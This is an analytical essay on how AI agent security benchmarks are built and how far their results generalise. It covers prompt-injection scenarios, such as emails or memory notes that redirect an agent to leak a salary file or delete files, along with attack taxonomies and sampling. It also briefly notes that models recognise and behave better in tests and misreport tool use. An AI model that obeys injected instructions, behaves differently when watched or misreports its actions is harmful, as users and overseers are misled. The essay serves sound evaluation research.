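Writing by hand was the most common source of items in the review by Bean and colleagues, but authors differ in how much they disclose and check. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, describes 128 hand-written scenarios in a balanced grid of four kinds of tool (files, calendar, mail and payments) and four attacker goals, with eight contexts for each pairing. Before testing any model, Hagverdiyev ran each scenario's harmless and hostile actions to confirm that both worked, so no agent could pass merely because the attack was impossible.

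The labels also went through an audit. Two passes by a Claude model agreed on what the user's task authorised in all 128 scenarios, but agreed on whether the hostile action was harmful in only 104. A third pass settled the other 24. A human reviewer other than the author then examined those 24, along with 16 of the agreed cases, and confirmed all 40. Hagverdiyev calls this a sampled audit because no second person labelled the whole set. The reviewer's task was to check the labels, not to judge whether the scenarios resemble what attackers do.

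CoSec froze its scenarios before the evaluation and did not select or rewrite them in response to any agent. This avoids the distortion in AgentRedBench, which kept only the scenarios that had defeated one particular model. CoSec's fixed-community scenarios also vary one thing at a time. Within a given setting, all seven strategies in a family of attacks involve the same secret, owner and legitimate task, so a difference between strategies cannot come from a difference in secrets. CoSec describes the set of seven as "a coverage choice" and does not claim that attackers have exactly seven methods. One drawback is that the 112 fixed-community scenarios reuse only four settings.

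COPEX has 25 attack types with five variants each. Birhan and colleagues wrote the first variant of each type, had a language model draft the others, and then revised, ran and inspected the drafts. They kept a scenario if the trace showed the intended mechanism and the scoring matched the stated criterion. The attack did not have to succeed, and the suite retains one attack type that succeeded in under 1% of trials. The variants change the business setting, payload details or attack phase but preserve the mechanism, so COPEX is better described as a sample of 25 mechanisms than of 125 attacks.

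### Five claims and the support each needs

Drawing an important conclusion from an evaluation result usually takes more than one step. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that each step, such as from the tested cases to similar cases or from one site to another, requires its own evidence. The table orders five common claims by how much support they need beyond a well-built suite.

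| Claim | What it needs besides the suite |
|---|---|
| The system can fail in this way | Confirmation that the recorded failure is real |
| This change reduced failures on these scenarios | The same scenarios before and after, with everything else held fixed |
| System A resists attack better than system B | A known attack mix, or an advantage for A in every relevant class |
| The system fails against x% of attacks in the field | The attack mix and a fair sample within each class |
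| The system is safe | All of the above, no important class missing, and enough trials to detect rare harms |

A single genuine failure refutes the statement "this agent never sends out the salary file", no matter who chose the scenario or why. Kaur quantifies this evidence. If a test procedure wrongly reports a failure with probability ε, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system is capable of that failure by 1/ε. When failures are rare, a clean run barely changes those odds, because a system that fails rarely will usually pass too.

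The verifier's false-positive rate, ε, matters even when a suite claims only that a weakness exists. In CoSec, two annotators read 192 trials without seeing the automated verdicts. The automated verifier had caught every violation but had also wrongly flagged 5.9% of the trials that had no violation. At that rate, it would report about 12 violations over 208 scenarios for a perfectly secure agent. A score above zero is therefore not enough to show that a weakness exists. A person must also read the trace, or the failure must recur. The claim also holds only under the conditions of the test. If the scenario let the attacker write to the agent's memory, for example, the failure is evidence only about agents whose memory attackers can write to.

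Comparisons before and after a change need more control, which authored scenarios are well suited to provide. In Hagverdiyev's example, a user asks an agent to summarise a file, and the agent retrieves text containing an instruction to delete it. If the agent requests the deletion, the experimenter saves that request and submits it unchanged to four versions of the file service. One version accepts any valid credential, while the other three also check whether the user's task permits that action on that file. Since the request is identical, any difference in outcome comes from the service. Five small models made 6,374 valid decisions after exposure to the hostile text, and 2,054 of these were requests outside the user's task. The permissive service carried out 1,649 of those requests, and the restricted versions carried out none. The remaining 405 failed for other reasons, so Hagverdiyev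 does not credit the restrictions with stopping them.

The finding of zero successful attacks depends on the scenarios. Every attack asked for a forbidden action or resource, so a correctly working check was bound to stop it, as Hagverdiyev acknowledges. In an earlier pilot, an agent made a legitimate payment twice, and the restriction allowed both payments because each was within the task. A suite with many attacks of that kind would show a smaller benefit. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because a check that can only refuse requests cannot make the same request more harmful.

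No such reasoning supports the direction of the effect in CoSec's own before-and-after test. CoSec tested one safety instruction on two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. With OpenClaw, privacy violations fell from 172 of the 208 scenarios to 122, too large a drop to attribute to chance. With Hermes, they stayed at 200. The drop is good evidence about OpenClaw on these scenarios, but the effect did not carry over even to another program running the same model. Mitchell (2012) warned that some effects found in psychology laboratories may exist only in a particular laboratory design, and that others may extend only to a narrow range of people and situations.

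### When the attack mix decides the ranking

Mook's defence does not cover rankings, because a buyer who asks which agent is more secure wants to know about attacks outside the laboratory. Suppose system A fails against 5% of email attacks and 40% of memory attacks, while system B fails against 15% of each.

| | Email attacks | Memory attacks | Mix of 80% email, 20% memory | Mix of 20% email, 80% memory |
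|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 5% | 40% | 12% | 33% |
| System B | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Both overall scores for A are correct, and neither system has changed between the columns. If m is the share of memory attacks, A's failure rate is (5 + 35m)%. This equals B's 15% when m is 2/7, or about 29%. A ranks first below that share, and B ranks first above it.

CoSec's results include a real case with almost the same turning point. Hermes running GPT 5.6 Sol violated privacy in 55.3% of scenarios, and OpenClaw running Gemini 3.5 Flash in 52.9%, a difference of five scenarios out of 208. Against indirect injection, as in the salary-file example, Hermes's rate was 9.6% and OpenClaw's was 65.4%. The suite gives indirect injection a quarter of the weight. If that share rises above about 28%, with the other three families still weighted equally, OpenClaw has the higher overall rate. At 40%,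 the overall rates are about 46% for Hermes and 55% for OpenClaw.

The order of the two best models in COPEX depends on how the results are averaged. Averaged over the 25 attack types, attacks succeeded 44.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.7 and 45.1% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Birhan and colleagues also group the types by the part of the system where the attack enters, which gives four entry surfaces with 3 to 11 types each. Weighting the surfaces equally gives 47.2% for Opus and 46.4% for Sonnet. Since nothing in the suite favours one average over the other and the gaps are small, it is reasonable to treat the two models as about level.

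Close rankings are also hard to establish even when everyone agrees on the mix. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced the US standards agency's statistical guide in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because a different sample of questions would have given different results. Some pairs of models in NIST's data may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. For an authored suite, that population is roughly the scenarios that the same authors might have written on another day.

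If system A fails no more often than system B in every class, no mix of those classes can give B a lower overall failure rate. The difference between the overall rates is Σ w_k (a_k − b_k), where w_k is the weight of class k and a_k and b_k are the two systems' failure rates in it. Weights cannot be negative, so no term in this sum is positive. In COPEX, attacks succeeded less often against Sonnet 4.6 than against Grok 4.3 for 19 of the 25 types and equally often for the other six. A buyer who cares only about those types can therefore prefer Sonnet without knowing how common any of them is, although each rate comes from only 15 trials.

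The exception depends on how finely the authors divide the classes. Sonnet did at least as well as GPT-5 Mini on all four entry surfaces. But on one type of client-surface attack, where a tool's description does not match what the tool does, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time against Sonnet and 6.7% against GPT-5 Mini. If that type made up most of the client attacks in the field, the order on that surface would reverse. Even an advantage in every class does not show how the models would compare in a class that the suite lacks.

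### Rates in the field and statements of safety

Hagverdiyev calls the published rates "descriptive estimates for a constructed corpus, not population attack rates". Birhan and colleagues say that their success rates apply to attacks that have already reached the model. The danger in practice also depends on how common an attack is, what access it requires and what it costs. A company therefore could not work out how many incidents to expect in a year, even from a perfect estimate of the failure rate per attack.

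Claiming that a system is safe goes further still, and the claim usually rests on a test with no failures. Kaur calculates that zero failures in 520 independent trials puts the failure rate below 0.57%, with 95% confidence. However, scenarios written as variations on a theme are not independent. With families of ten and a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, 520 trials carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. Rare harms are also easy to miss. A system that fails once in 10,000 attempts will pass all 520 trials about 95% of the time.

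More trials would help with these two problems but not with a missing class. The 0.57% limit holds for attacks drawn the same way as those in the test. Kaur shows that without an assumption linking the test to deployment, a clean result sets no upper limit on failures in deployment, because they may all come from attacks the test hardly covers, such as the memory attacks missing from the office agent's two-class suite. Only an argument about coverage can close this gap, whether it comes from a taxonomy, a record of attacks or a panel of experts.

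Kaur argues that clean results still have some value. Suppose a system fails on either 1% or 0.5% of attacks like those tested. Then 520 independent trials without a failure multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. An evaluator may report this without claiming that the system is safe.

### Readers who ignore the limits

Critics can reply that readers overlook the stated limits of a claim. A paper may warn late in the text that its rates are not field rates, but the buyer sees only a league table. Some evaluators design for this buyer. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from MLCommons, gives non-technical users who ask "Should I buy this system?" a single top-level grade, along with grades for each hazard and a statement of limitations. DARPA had likewise wanted one figure for comparing intrusion detectors.

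Defenders of authored suites answer that authors should publish results by class, so that readers can weight the classes themselves. Birhan and colleagues recommend reporting each attack and each entry surface separately. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the same point for regulators, arguing that averaging should not let strong evidence on one dimension hide a serious weakness on another. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) goes further by calling for results on every test item, which would let a buyer sort the scenarios into different classes.

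Class-level results help even a buyer that doesn't know the exact mix of attacks it faces. To choose between systems A and B, the buyer only needs to judge whether memory attacks make up more or less than 29% of the threat. Under the regulatory framework, when the evidence leaves several possibilities open, the test is whether the same decision would be justified under each. If the buyer thinks memory attacks could be 40% to 90% of the threat, B is the better choice throughout that range. If its range is 10% to 60%, it learns that the suite's results cannot settle which system to buy.

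This answer works well for a company with security staff but is much less useful to a buyer who looks only at the grade. Results for each class are also less precise than results for the whole suite, because they rest on fewer trials. The authors could also do more to discourage the misreading. Birhan and colleagues caution against single-number rankings, yet their abstract gives a mean success rate of 64.4% over all attacks and models, and CoSec's main table orders the agents within each program by their overall violation rate.

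## The case for building the suite on a taxonomy

A suite's results don't show which attacks its builders forgot, but a taxonomy compiled by others can reveal some omissions. If the taxonomy has a class for attacks on an agent's memory and the suite has no scenarios in that class, any reader can see the gap. With such a taxonomy, the evaluators who gave the office agent a score of 6% would have noticed that their suite covered two classes and left another empty.

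### From a list of classes to a grid

The evaluator chooses a taxonomy, notes its version and strikes out the classes that cannot apply to the system under test, giving a reason for each. Crossing the remaining classes with the settings in which the system works produces a grid. For each cell, the evaluator decides what would count as an attack of that class in that setting, writes scenarios and records how many there are. The published grid includes the empty cells. For the office agent it might look like this (the numbers are invented):

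| Attack class | Sorting mail | Preparing payroll | Booking travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in an email | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Instructions in a shared document | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| False notes in the agent's memory | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Messages from another agent | not applicable | not applicable | 0 |

The 30 scenarios fill six of the ten applicable cells, and the evaluator can name the four that are empty. Readers can also dispute the exclusions. For example, the evaluator may have marked two cells as not applicable because only a travel company's booking agent can send this agent messages. A reader who knows that the payroll department is about to install its own agent can object.

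Shared classes make suites easier to compare. Two teams that use the same grid can compare results cell by cell, even if one wrote 30 scenarios and the other 300. *A Survey on Agentic Security* could compare the coverage of different benchmarks only because it applied one list of channels to all of them.

An external list also reduces a suite's dependence on what one team happens to remember. The best-known list in computer security is ATT&CK, maintained by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. *MITRE ATT&CK®* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a common taxonomy for attackers and defenders, and recommends it for planning tests. MITRE's *Contribute* page credits several hundred outside people and companies with additions to the list.

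### What the external taxonomies rest on

MITRE began ATT&CK in 2013 for a project that tested how well sensors could detect intruders already inside a Windows network. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a *tactic* as an attacker's reason for an action, such as obtaining passwords, and a *technique* as a way of doing it. The DARPA evaluation's classes resembled tactics, and McHugh objected that attacks with the same aim left quite different traces. Techniques are therefore probably the better unit for a suite that tests detectors.

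Version 20 of ATT&CK, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates to October, lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks. The list is based mainly on observed incidents. MITRE excludes hypothetical techniques, laboratory demonstrations, and methods that only red teams (people who attack a system to test it) have used. The rule in MITRE's FAQ is slightly looser because it admits published research on new techniques that closely resemble what attackers already do. Under either rule, an attack that nobody has publicly reported is unlikely to be added.

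ATLAS, MITRE's companion list for attacks on AI systems, includes techniques with weaker evidence but labels them. The edition described in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. MITRE and the security company Zenity had developed its new techniques for agents. The edition also graded each technique's maturity. "Feasible" means that researchers have shown the technique to work, and the highest grade means that it has been used in a real incident. Cunningham (2026) reports that MITRE has since added techniques, case studies and a filter for maturity. An evaluator can therefore build one suite from observed attacks and another from those known only in the laboratory. MITRE (2026) separately mapped attacks on the OpenClaw agent program onto ATLAS and looked for techniques that attackers especially rely on. Those would be natural cells to fill first.

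Three other lists depend more on research or expert opinion. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) sorts flaws in software and hardware. Many of its entries cite known vulnerabilities, but a flaw can enter the list before anyone has exploited it. An evaluator who uses CWE still has to work out how an attacker would exploit each flaw. The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning organises the research literature by features such as the attacker's goals and capabilities. OWASP, a software security foundation, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. It lists the ten risks that its expert contributors considered most important, so a suite with a scenario for every entry may still omit much of the threat.

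### What red-team studies have covered

A taxonomy can expose gaps in a whole field as well as in a single suite. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, coded 66 studies of agent security into 32 families of threat. They described each family along four dimensions:

- the part of the system that the attack affects, such as memory or planning
- the boundary across which it enters or spreads, such as the one between an agent and a tool
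- the security property that it violates, such as confidentiality
- the arrangement of agents in which researchers have tested it

They then mapped onto this framework 22 studies that had carried out attacks and 11 benchmarks.

A taxonomy with several dimensions can separate attacks that a single label would merge. In the AiTM study, an attacker intercepts messages between agents and changes what the agents do. In the MAMA study, one agent extracts private data from another. Both attacks cross the boundary between agents, but AiTM measures altered behaviour and MAMA measures lost confidentiality. Agents linked in a chain were particularly vulnerable in AiTM, but chains were generally among the arrangements that leaked less in MAMA. Baek and colleagues see no contradiction, because the two studies gave attackers different powers and measured different harms. But a suite with a single class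 called "multi-agent attacks" could make chains look safe or dangerous, depending on which kind of attack it included.

The 22 studies concentrated on prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoned memory and attacks through tools. They focused less on failures of human oversight, weaknesses in governance, and compromises that persist across sessions. Sixteen of the studies and ten of the 11 benchmarks tested single agents, and only seven of the 22 studies tested a defence.

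These figures cover only studies that released at least one public artefact, such as code, attack prompts, test data or evaluation scripts. Baek and colleagues say that their counts describe the selected studies and do not show that research is missing elsewhere. The restriction could explain some of the unevenness, because a file of hostile emails is easy to release, whereas a trial in which a company's employees approve or reject an agent's requests may involve confidential records. The size of this effect is unknown without the same counts for the excluded studies. The benchmarks are not an independent check, because ten of them belong to studies already in the sample.

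The review also shows that a shared list of classes alone does not make success rates comparable. One benchmark counts an attack as successful when the model writes forbidden text, another when the agent picks a malicious tool, and another when a file or account has changed. Baek and colleagues recommend reporting separately whether the attack altered the model's response, redirected the agent, or caused verifiable harm. In the office example, a draft email with the salary file attached would count as redirecting the agent, but not as verifiable harm until the agent sends it.

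### A suite whose authors wrote the taxonomy

*ClawSafety* also has a grid, but it defines its own classes. It crosses five professional settings with three channels of attack (emails, web pages, and skill files, which contain procedures for the agent to follow). Each of the 15 combinations has eight cases, 120 in all, so the grid reveals no omissions.

Comparing ClawSafety's grid with a list from elsewhere reveals gaps. The review *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"; Dehghantanha, 2026) lists eight entry points for attacks on agents, including the agent's writable memory, messages between agents, and the index of documents that an agent searches. ClawSafety has no channel for these three, but a reader who saw only the full grid could think its coverage was complete.

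The choice of classes also limits what the results can explain. ClawSafety pairs each profession with its own kind of harm, such as stolen data in software engineering, lost money in finance and exposed client strategy in law. Attacks succeeded most often in infrastructure operations and least often in law, but no profession appears with another's harm, so the effect of the profession cannot be separated from that of the harm. The dimensions themselves were apparently hard to settle, since the introduction lists them as harm, channel and type of task, while the methods section replaces type of task with type of harmful action and redefines harm by profession.

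Each cell's eight cases are spread unevenly over five harmful actions. About three leak data, one or two change files, one or two substitute a false payee or destination, one forwards credentials, and one destroys files. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 65% of the time for data leaks, 30–35% for file changes and substitutions, and never for credential forwarding or file destruction. The published overall success rate against the model is 40%, but it would be about 26% if the five actions had equal weight.

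A taxonomy determines which cells need scenarios, but the suite's builders still have to choose the attacks and decide how much effort to put into each. *ClawSafety* went through five generations of hostile emails and 23 web attack designs. None of the first 12 web designs compromised any of the leading models, but web attacks in the final suite succeeded 38.4% of the time on average. A team that stopped after the twelfth design could have filled the same cells with the same number of cases and reported a web attack success rate near zero.

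### Making a taxonomy where none exists

For a new kind of system, evaluators may have to construct the classes themselves. A systematic literature review is the most direct way to avoid relying on memory. Baek and colleagues searched six databases with a stated query, followed citations from relevant papers, applied inclusion rules, and merged overlapping descriptions. Other researchers can repeat the search and dispute particular decisions.

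Building a taxonomy from the literature still takes judgement in choosing search terms, setting rules for inclusion and deciding what to merge. The main query named prompt injection and poisoning but not approval or oversight, although its general terms, such as "attack" and "threat", would have found many papers on both. The number of classes is also a choice. Dehghantanha reduced a partly overlapping literature to eight entry points, while *Connecting the Dots* has 32 families. A long list can rest on fewer sources than its length suggests. Guo and colleagues' *Systematic Analysis of MCP Security* (2025) supports at least 12 of the 32 families and is the only source for one of them, the abuse of an agent's credentials and delegated authority.

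An *attack tree*, a method that the security specialist Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, starts from an outcome the attacker wants and works backwards. Suppose the attacker wants to get the salary file out of the company. The attacker has to get an instruction to the agent, and the agent needs a way to send the file out. The instruction could arrive through an email, a shared document or a note in the agent's memory. The file could leave as an attachment or through a shared folder. Three ways in and two ways out give six routes, each of which becomes a scenario. The tree makes it hard to overlook a route whose parts are already in it. But the analyst chooses those parts and the starting outcome, so a tree about stealing the salary file won't include an attack that deletes the calendar.

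Hazard analysis, which engineers developed to prevent accidents, starts with what the system can do. In Nancy Leveson's version, devised at MIT, the analyst takes each action and asks when it would be dangerous to perform it, omit it, perform it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. For an agent that forwards email, the analyst might list sending the salary file to an outsider, failing to pass on a fraud warning, forwarding a contract before the manager approves it, and continuing to forward mail to someone who has left the company. An author thinking only about injected instructions might have missed the last two. The analyst must still decide which losses matter and work out how an attacker could cause them, because the method does not assume an attacker.

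The *facet method* of the sociologist Louis Guttman generates cases from a sentence with several slots, called facets. For the office agent, the sentence might be:

> An outsider uses [an email / a shared document / the agent's memory] to try to make the agent [disclose / alter / delete] [staff records / payment details] while it is [sorting mail / preparing a report].

The sentence yields 36 combinations (3 × 3 × 2 × 2). An author listing attacks from recall might not have thought of some of them, such as a false note in the agent's memory that leads it to alter payment details while preparing a report. Critics can also name exactly what they would add. If someone points out that an attack may take effect in a later session, the evaluator adds a facet for delay, with the values "same session" and "later session", which raises the total to 72.

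Strict crossing can also reveal combinations that a literature review leaves blank. Dehghantanha pairs the eight entry points with seven attacker goals, and the table marks 23 of the 56 pairs. It lists fraud only under attacks through outside services and programming interfaces. Yet one of the emails in *ClawSafety* gets an agent to accept false details for a bank transfer, which is fraud through ordinary content. Dehghantanha does not claim that the unmarked pairs are impossible, but a facet design would have required considering whether each one is possible.

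Evaluators use their judgement mainly to choose the facets and their values. They also use it when some combinations make no sense or when there are too many to build. Drawing combinations at random from the full set removes one opportunity for bias and gives every combination a known chance of selection. However, that chance applies only to the set the evaluator defined, and attackers may use some combinations constantly and others never.

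### The weights in a list of classes

A list of classes doesn't show how often each class occurs, so evaluators who want one score often weight every class equally. The score then depends on how the attacks are divided into classes. Suppose a system fails against 60% of attacks in one class and 10% in each of three others. Its average failure rate is (60 + 10 + 10 + 10)/4, or 22.5%. If the first class is split into three, and the system fails against 60% of attacks in each, the average rises to (180 + 30)/6, or 35%, although neither the system nor the attacks have changed. Merging the other three classes into one instead would also produce 35%. A rival that fails against 25% of attacks in every class would rank below this system before the split and above it afterwards.

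Real taxonomies change in this way. In April 2026, version 19 of MITRE's ATT&CK replaced the tactic Defense Evasion with two new ones, Stealth and Defense Impairment, bringing the total for company networks to 15 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). In a suite that weighted tactics equally, the share of this material would have grown from 1/14 to 2/15, or from about 7% to 13%. If a detector missed 60% of attacks under the old tactic and 10% of all others, its overall miss rate would have risen from 13.6% to 16.7% because MITRE reorganized its tactics.

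Overlapping classes have a similar effect. In the framework of Baek and colleagues, false responses from a compromised tool and stolen access tokens each appear in two of the 32 families. This overlap is reasonable in a map of research, where one attack can be relevant to several topics, and the paper does not propose using the families as weights. An evaluator who used them that way would count some attacks twice.

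Defenders of taxonomies can reply that every suite with an overall score has weights, and that a taxonomy at least makes them visible. Evaluators can also keep a split from changing the score by dividing the original class's weight among its parts. In the example, each third of the weak class would get 1/12 of the total, and the score would stay at 22.5%. This keeps editions comparable, but it also preserves whatever weights the original division implied. Records of real attacks, where they exist, can supply frequencies for at least some classes. Otherwise, evaluators can report each class separately.

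### When every suite uses the same list

A widely used taxonomy can also leave the same gap in every suite built on it. If five teams test the office agent with suites based on a list that has no class for memory attacks, all five might report failure rates near 6%. A buyer could easily take these as five confirmations, even though no team tested memory attacks, which succeed 60% of the time. Five teams working without a taxonomy would probably miss more attacks in total, but they would not all miss the same ones, and one of them might think of the agent's memory.

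ATT&CK includes only attacks that real intruders are known to have used, so suites that rely on it alone will all tend to lack other attacks. Adding a second list helps less if the two have common origins. Baek and colleagues consulted both ATLAS and the OWASP work for terms and attack patterns, and Dehghantanha mapped the attacks in *SoK* to the same two sources.

Defenders of taxonomies answer that gaps are easier to repair in a public list than in one team's memory. Once someone finds a missing class, a single revision can alert every team that uses the list, whereas an attack that one team doesn't remember may stay missing from its suite. ATLAS gained its techniques for agents in this way, and version 20 of ATT&CK added techniques that target or use AI. Evaluators can also combine sources that have different weaknesses, such as ATT&CK for what intruders have done, the "feasible" techniques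 in ATLAS for what researchers have shown to be possible, and a hazard analysis for harms that neither group has yet caused.

This answer is stronger for known attacks. A revision can add a class only after someone has found or imagined an attack that belongs in it, and until then all the suites built on the taxonomy will lack it. Revisions also disrupt the comparisons a common taxonomy was supposed to allow, since a system may score worse under a new edition simply because the list has grown. Evaluators can separate this effect from a change in the system itself by running the old scenarios alongside the new ones and publishing both results.

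## The case for drawing scenarios from recorded attacks and real use

Evaluators who build on a taxonomy still have to write the attacks themselves and guess how common each class is. Some researchers would rather take both the attacks and their frequencies from records kept for other purposes. A log of real attacks can contain methods that nobody on the evaluation team would have thought of. It can also serve as a sampling frame, which hand-written suites lack, so evaluators can draw cases at random.

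Researchers have drawn test scenarios from lists of disclosed software vulnerabilities, observed attempts to misuse AI, and ordinary conversations with deployed models. Suites based on vulnerabilities or misuse attempts measure how well an AI model attacks, whereas the office agent's evaluators wanted to know how well it resists attacks. Both kinds of evaluation have the same sampling problem, because their scores are meant to represent more attacks than the suites contain.

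### Sampling disclosed vulnerabilities

Since 2016, Google has run OSS-Fuzz, a service that feeds huge numbers of random inputs to open-source programs and detects crashes. It has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 projects. For each one, it stores an input that triggers the flaw, alerts the developers and keeps checking whether they have fixed it.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) builds a suite of 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 projects out of these records. In the main task, an agent receives a program's unrepaired code and a short description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. The agent succeeds if its input crashes the old version but not the repaired one, so nobody has to judge the result.

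The selection rules are mostly mechanical. Wang and colleagues dropped a case if the developers' note on the fix was too vague or covered several flaws, if the stored input no longer reproduced the crash, or if the case largely duplicated another. A language model applied the first rule, with 96% precision in a human check of 300 cases. None of the rules depends on whether an agent succeeded, whereas AgentRedBench's pilot filter does.

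Without extended reasoning, the best of the 2025 models tested, Claude Sonnet 4, reproduced 17.9% of the flaws. GPT-5 with extended reasoning reproduced 22.0% of 300 flaws drawn at random from the full list of 1,507. The 95% interval of about 17% to 27% is therefore a sound estimate of how GPT-5 would do on the full list, but not on flaws outside it.

Records also make large suites easier to build. The earlier security suites that Wang and colleagues compared with theirs had at most 200 cases, partly because people had built them by hand. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) automated the construction further. Their suite covers 920 vulnerabilities in 139 projects, and agents must find and repair flaws as well as trigger them.

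The source of the records limits what such a suite can measure. CyberGym covers memory-safety flaws, mostly in C and C++ programs, because automatic crash detectors catch those reliably. Wang and colleagues cite industry reports in which such flaws make up more than 70% of severe vulnerabilities. But a mistake in a program's logic, such as one that lets a customer read another customer's invoices, causes no crash and so is not recorded. OSS-Fuzz also records vulnerabilities rather than attacks. Intruders may exploit one flaw constantly and ignore another, but a random draw from OSS-Fuzz is equally likely to select either.

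### Deriving tests from observed misuse

Records of what attackers have tried come closer than hand-built scenarios to the attacks an evaluation should represent. For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind started with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's threat intelligence group had catalogued. The attempts included researching known vulnerabilities, adding encryption to malware and writing more persuasive fraudulent emails. The team also used a public database of major incidents and detailed accounts of intrusions from the security firm Mandiant.

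They then picked out seven patterns of attack that were common, severe and likely to become easier with AI: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, zero-day attacks (which exploit unknown flaws), and two kinds of attack on websites. For each pattern, they used Mandiant's data and experts' estimates to find the stages that required the most time or skill from attackers. Finally, they selected 50 challenges from the private library of an outside firm, Pattern Labs, to test those stages.

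The tested model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. The overall success rate of 22% therefore depends heavily on how many challenges of each difficulty the suite contains.

The results by skill make a better case for using records. The model succeeded on 40% of the challenges in operational security, which includes avoiding detection, but on only 6.25% of those in exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues found that existing evaluations concentrated on exploitation and often neglected evasion and staying hidden inside a network. A suite made up only of exploitation challenges would have made this model look much less useful to an attacker. (With 50 challenges split among four skills, each rate rests on few cases.)

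The records shaped the list of topics, but experts still wrote the scenarios. The selection criteria can also conflict, as DARPA's aims did, because the most common attacks may not be the most severe or the ones that AI helps most. Google can catalogue only the misuse it observes. Part of its data covers how hacking groups it already knew about used Gemini, so a group running another company's model on its own computers could easily go unnoticed.

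### Sampling deployment traffic

Before releasing a model, a developer can test it on what users asked the previous one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this. They draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, keep the conversation up to that point, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or lying about tool use. They use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release.

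The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, corporate accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software and from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Williams and colleagues say their estimates best represent this filtered traffic.

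They compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among categories where misbehaviour rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 7. Both sets of prompts came from real users. The main difference was that the simulation used a random sample while the Challenging Prompts were past failures, so using real prompts is not enough to make a suite representative.

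The simulation did less well against a simple forecast that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, and a preregistered test found no overall advantage. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser to do sums but behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the test environment and the live service.

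One point in the method's favour is that the developer could discover even an error of this size. OpenAI can check a forecast against live traffic after release, whereas a hand-built suite with no declared population yields no forecast to check. However, the same graders score both the simulation and the live traffic, so a failure they cannot recognise would be missing from both.

Real conversations also look less like tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as evaluations or ordinary use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every conventional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a user. Most of the giveaways were obvious, such as exam-style questions, so authors could remove some of them from a hand-built suite.

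This approach has so far been used little to test resistance to attack. The tracked categories concern what a model says and does to its own user, and none of the 19 listed in a companion study covers prompt injection. OpenAI says the technique is general enough to apply to any property of a deployed model, so a developer could add a category for prompt injection if enough of the recorded conversations contain attacks.

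### Known risks and real-world frequencies

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, make a broader case for tying scores to real use. They reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, found by searching conference papers and preprints for "benchmark" together with terms such as "safety", "bias" or "adversarial". Two authors coded ten items and compared their labels, and the team revised the coding rules. All the authors then divided up the benchmarks, checked one another's coding and settled disagreements by discussion.

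They sorted the benchmarks by whether evaluators are aware of a risk and whether they understand it.

| Category | What the benchmarks test | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Documented risks, with fixed tests such as a list of jailbreak prompts | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Risks that evaluators expect but do not fully understand, such as new jailbreaks found by automated search | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Problems documented in other fields but overlooked in safety testing, such as failure on unfamiliar data | 5 |
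| Unknown unknowns | Failures that nobody anticipated | 2 |

The exact shares deserve some caution. Yu and colleagues coded benchmarks in batches until new batches stopped adding new patterns, after about 160, and then continued to 210 to check. This method is good for finding out what kinds of benchmark exist, but less reliable for estimating how common each kind is. Sorting benchmarks into categories also takes judgement, and the description of the coding gives no measure of agreement like the kappa that Bean and colleagues reported. Still, a great many benchmarks would have to change category to alter the overall result.

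Recorded attacks would do little to correct this imbalance. An attack in a database is already known, so most suites built from records would add to the 170. Records can help more with another weakness that Yu and colleagues identify. Most of the benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of pass-or-fail outcomes, which leaves out how often each kind of request occurs.

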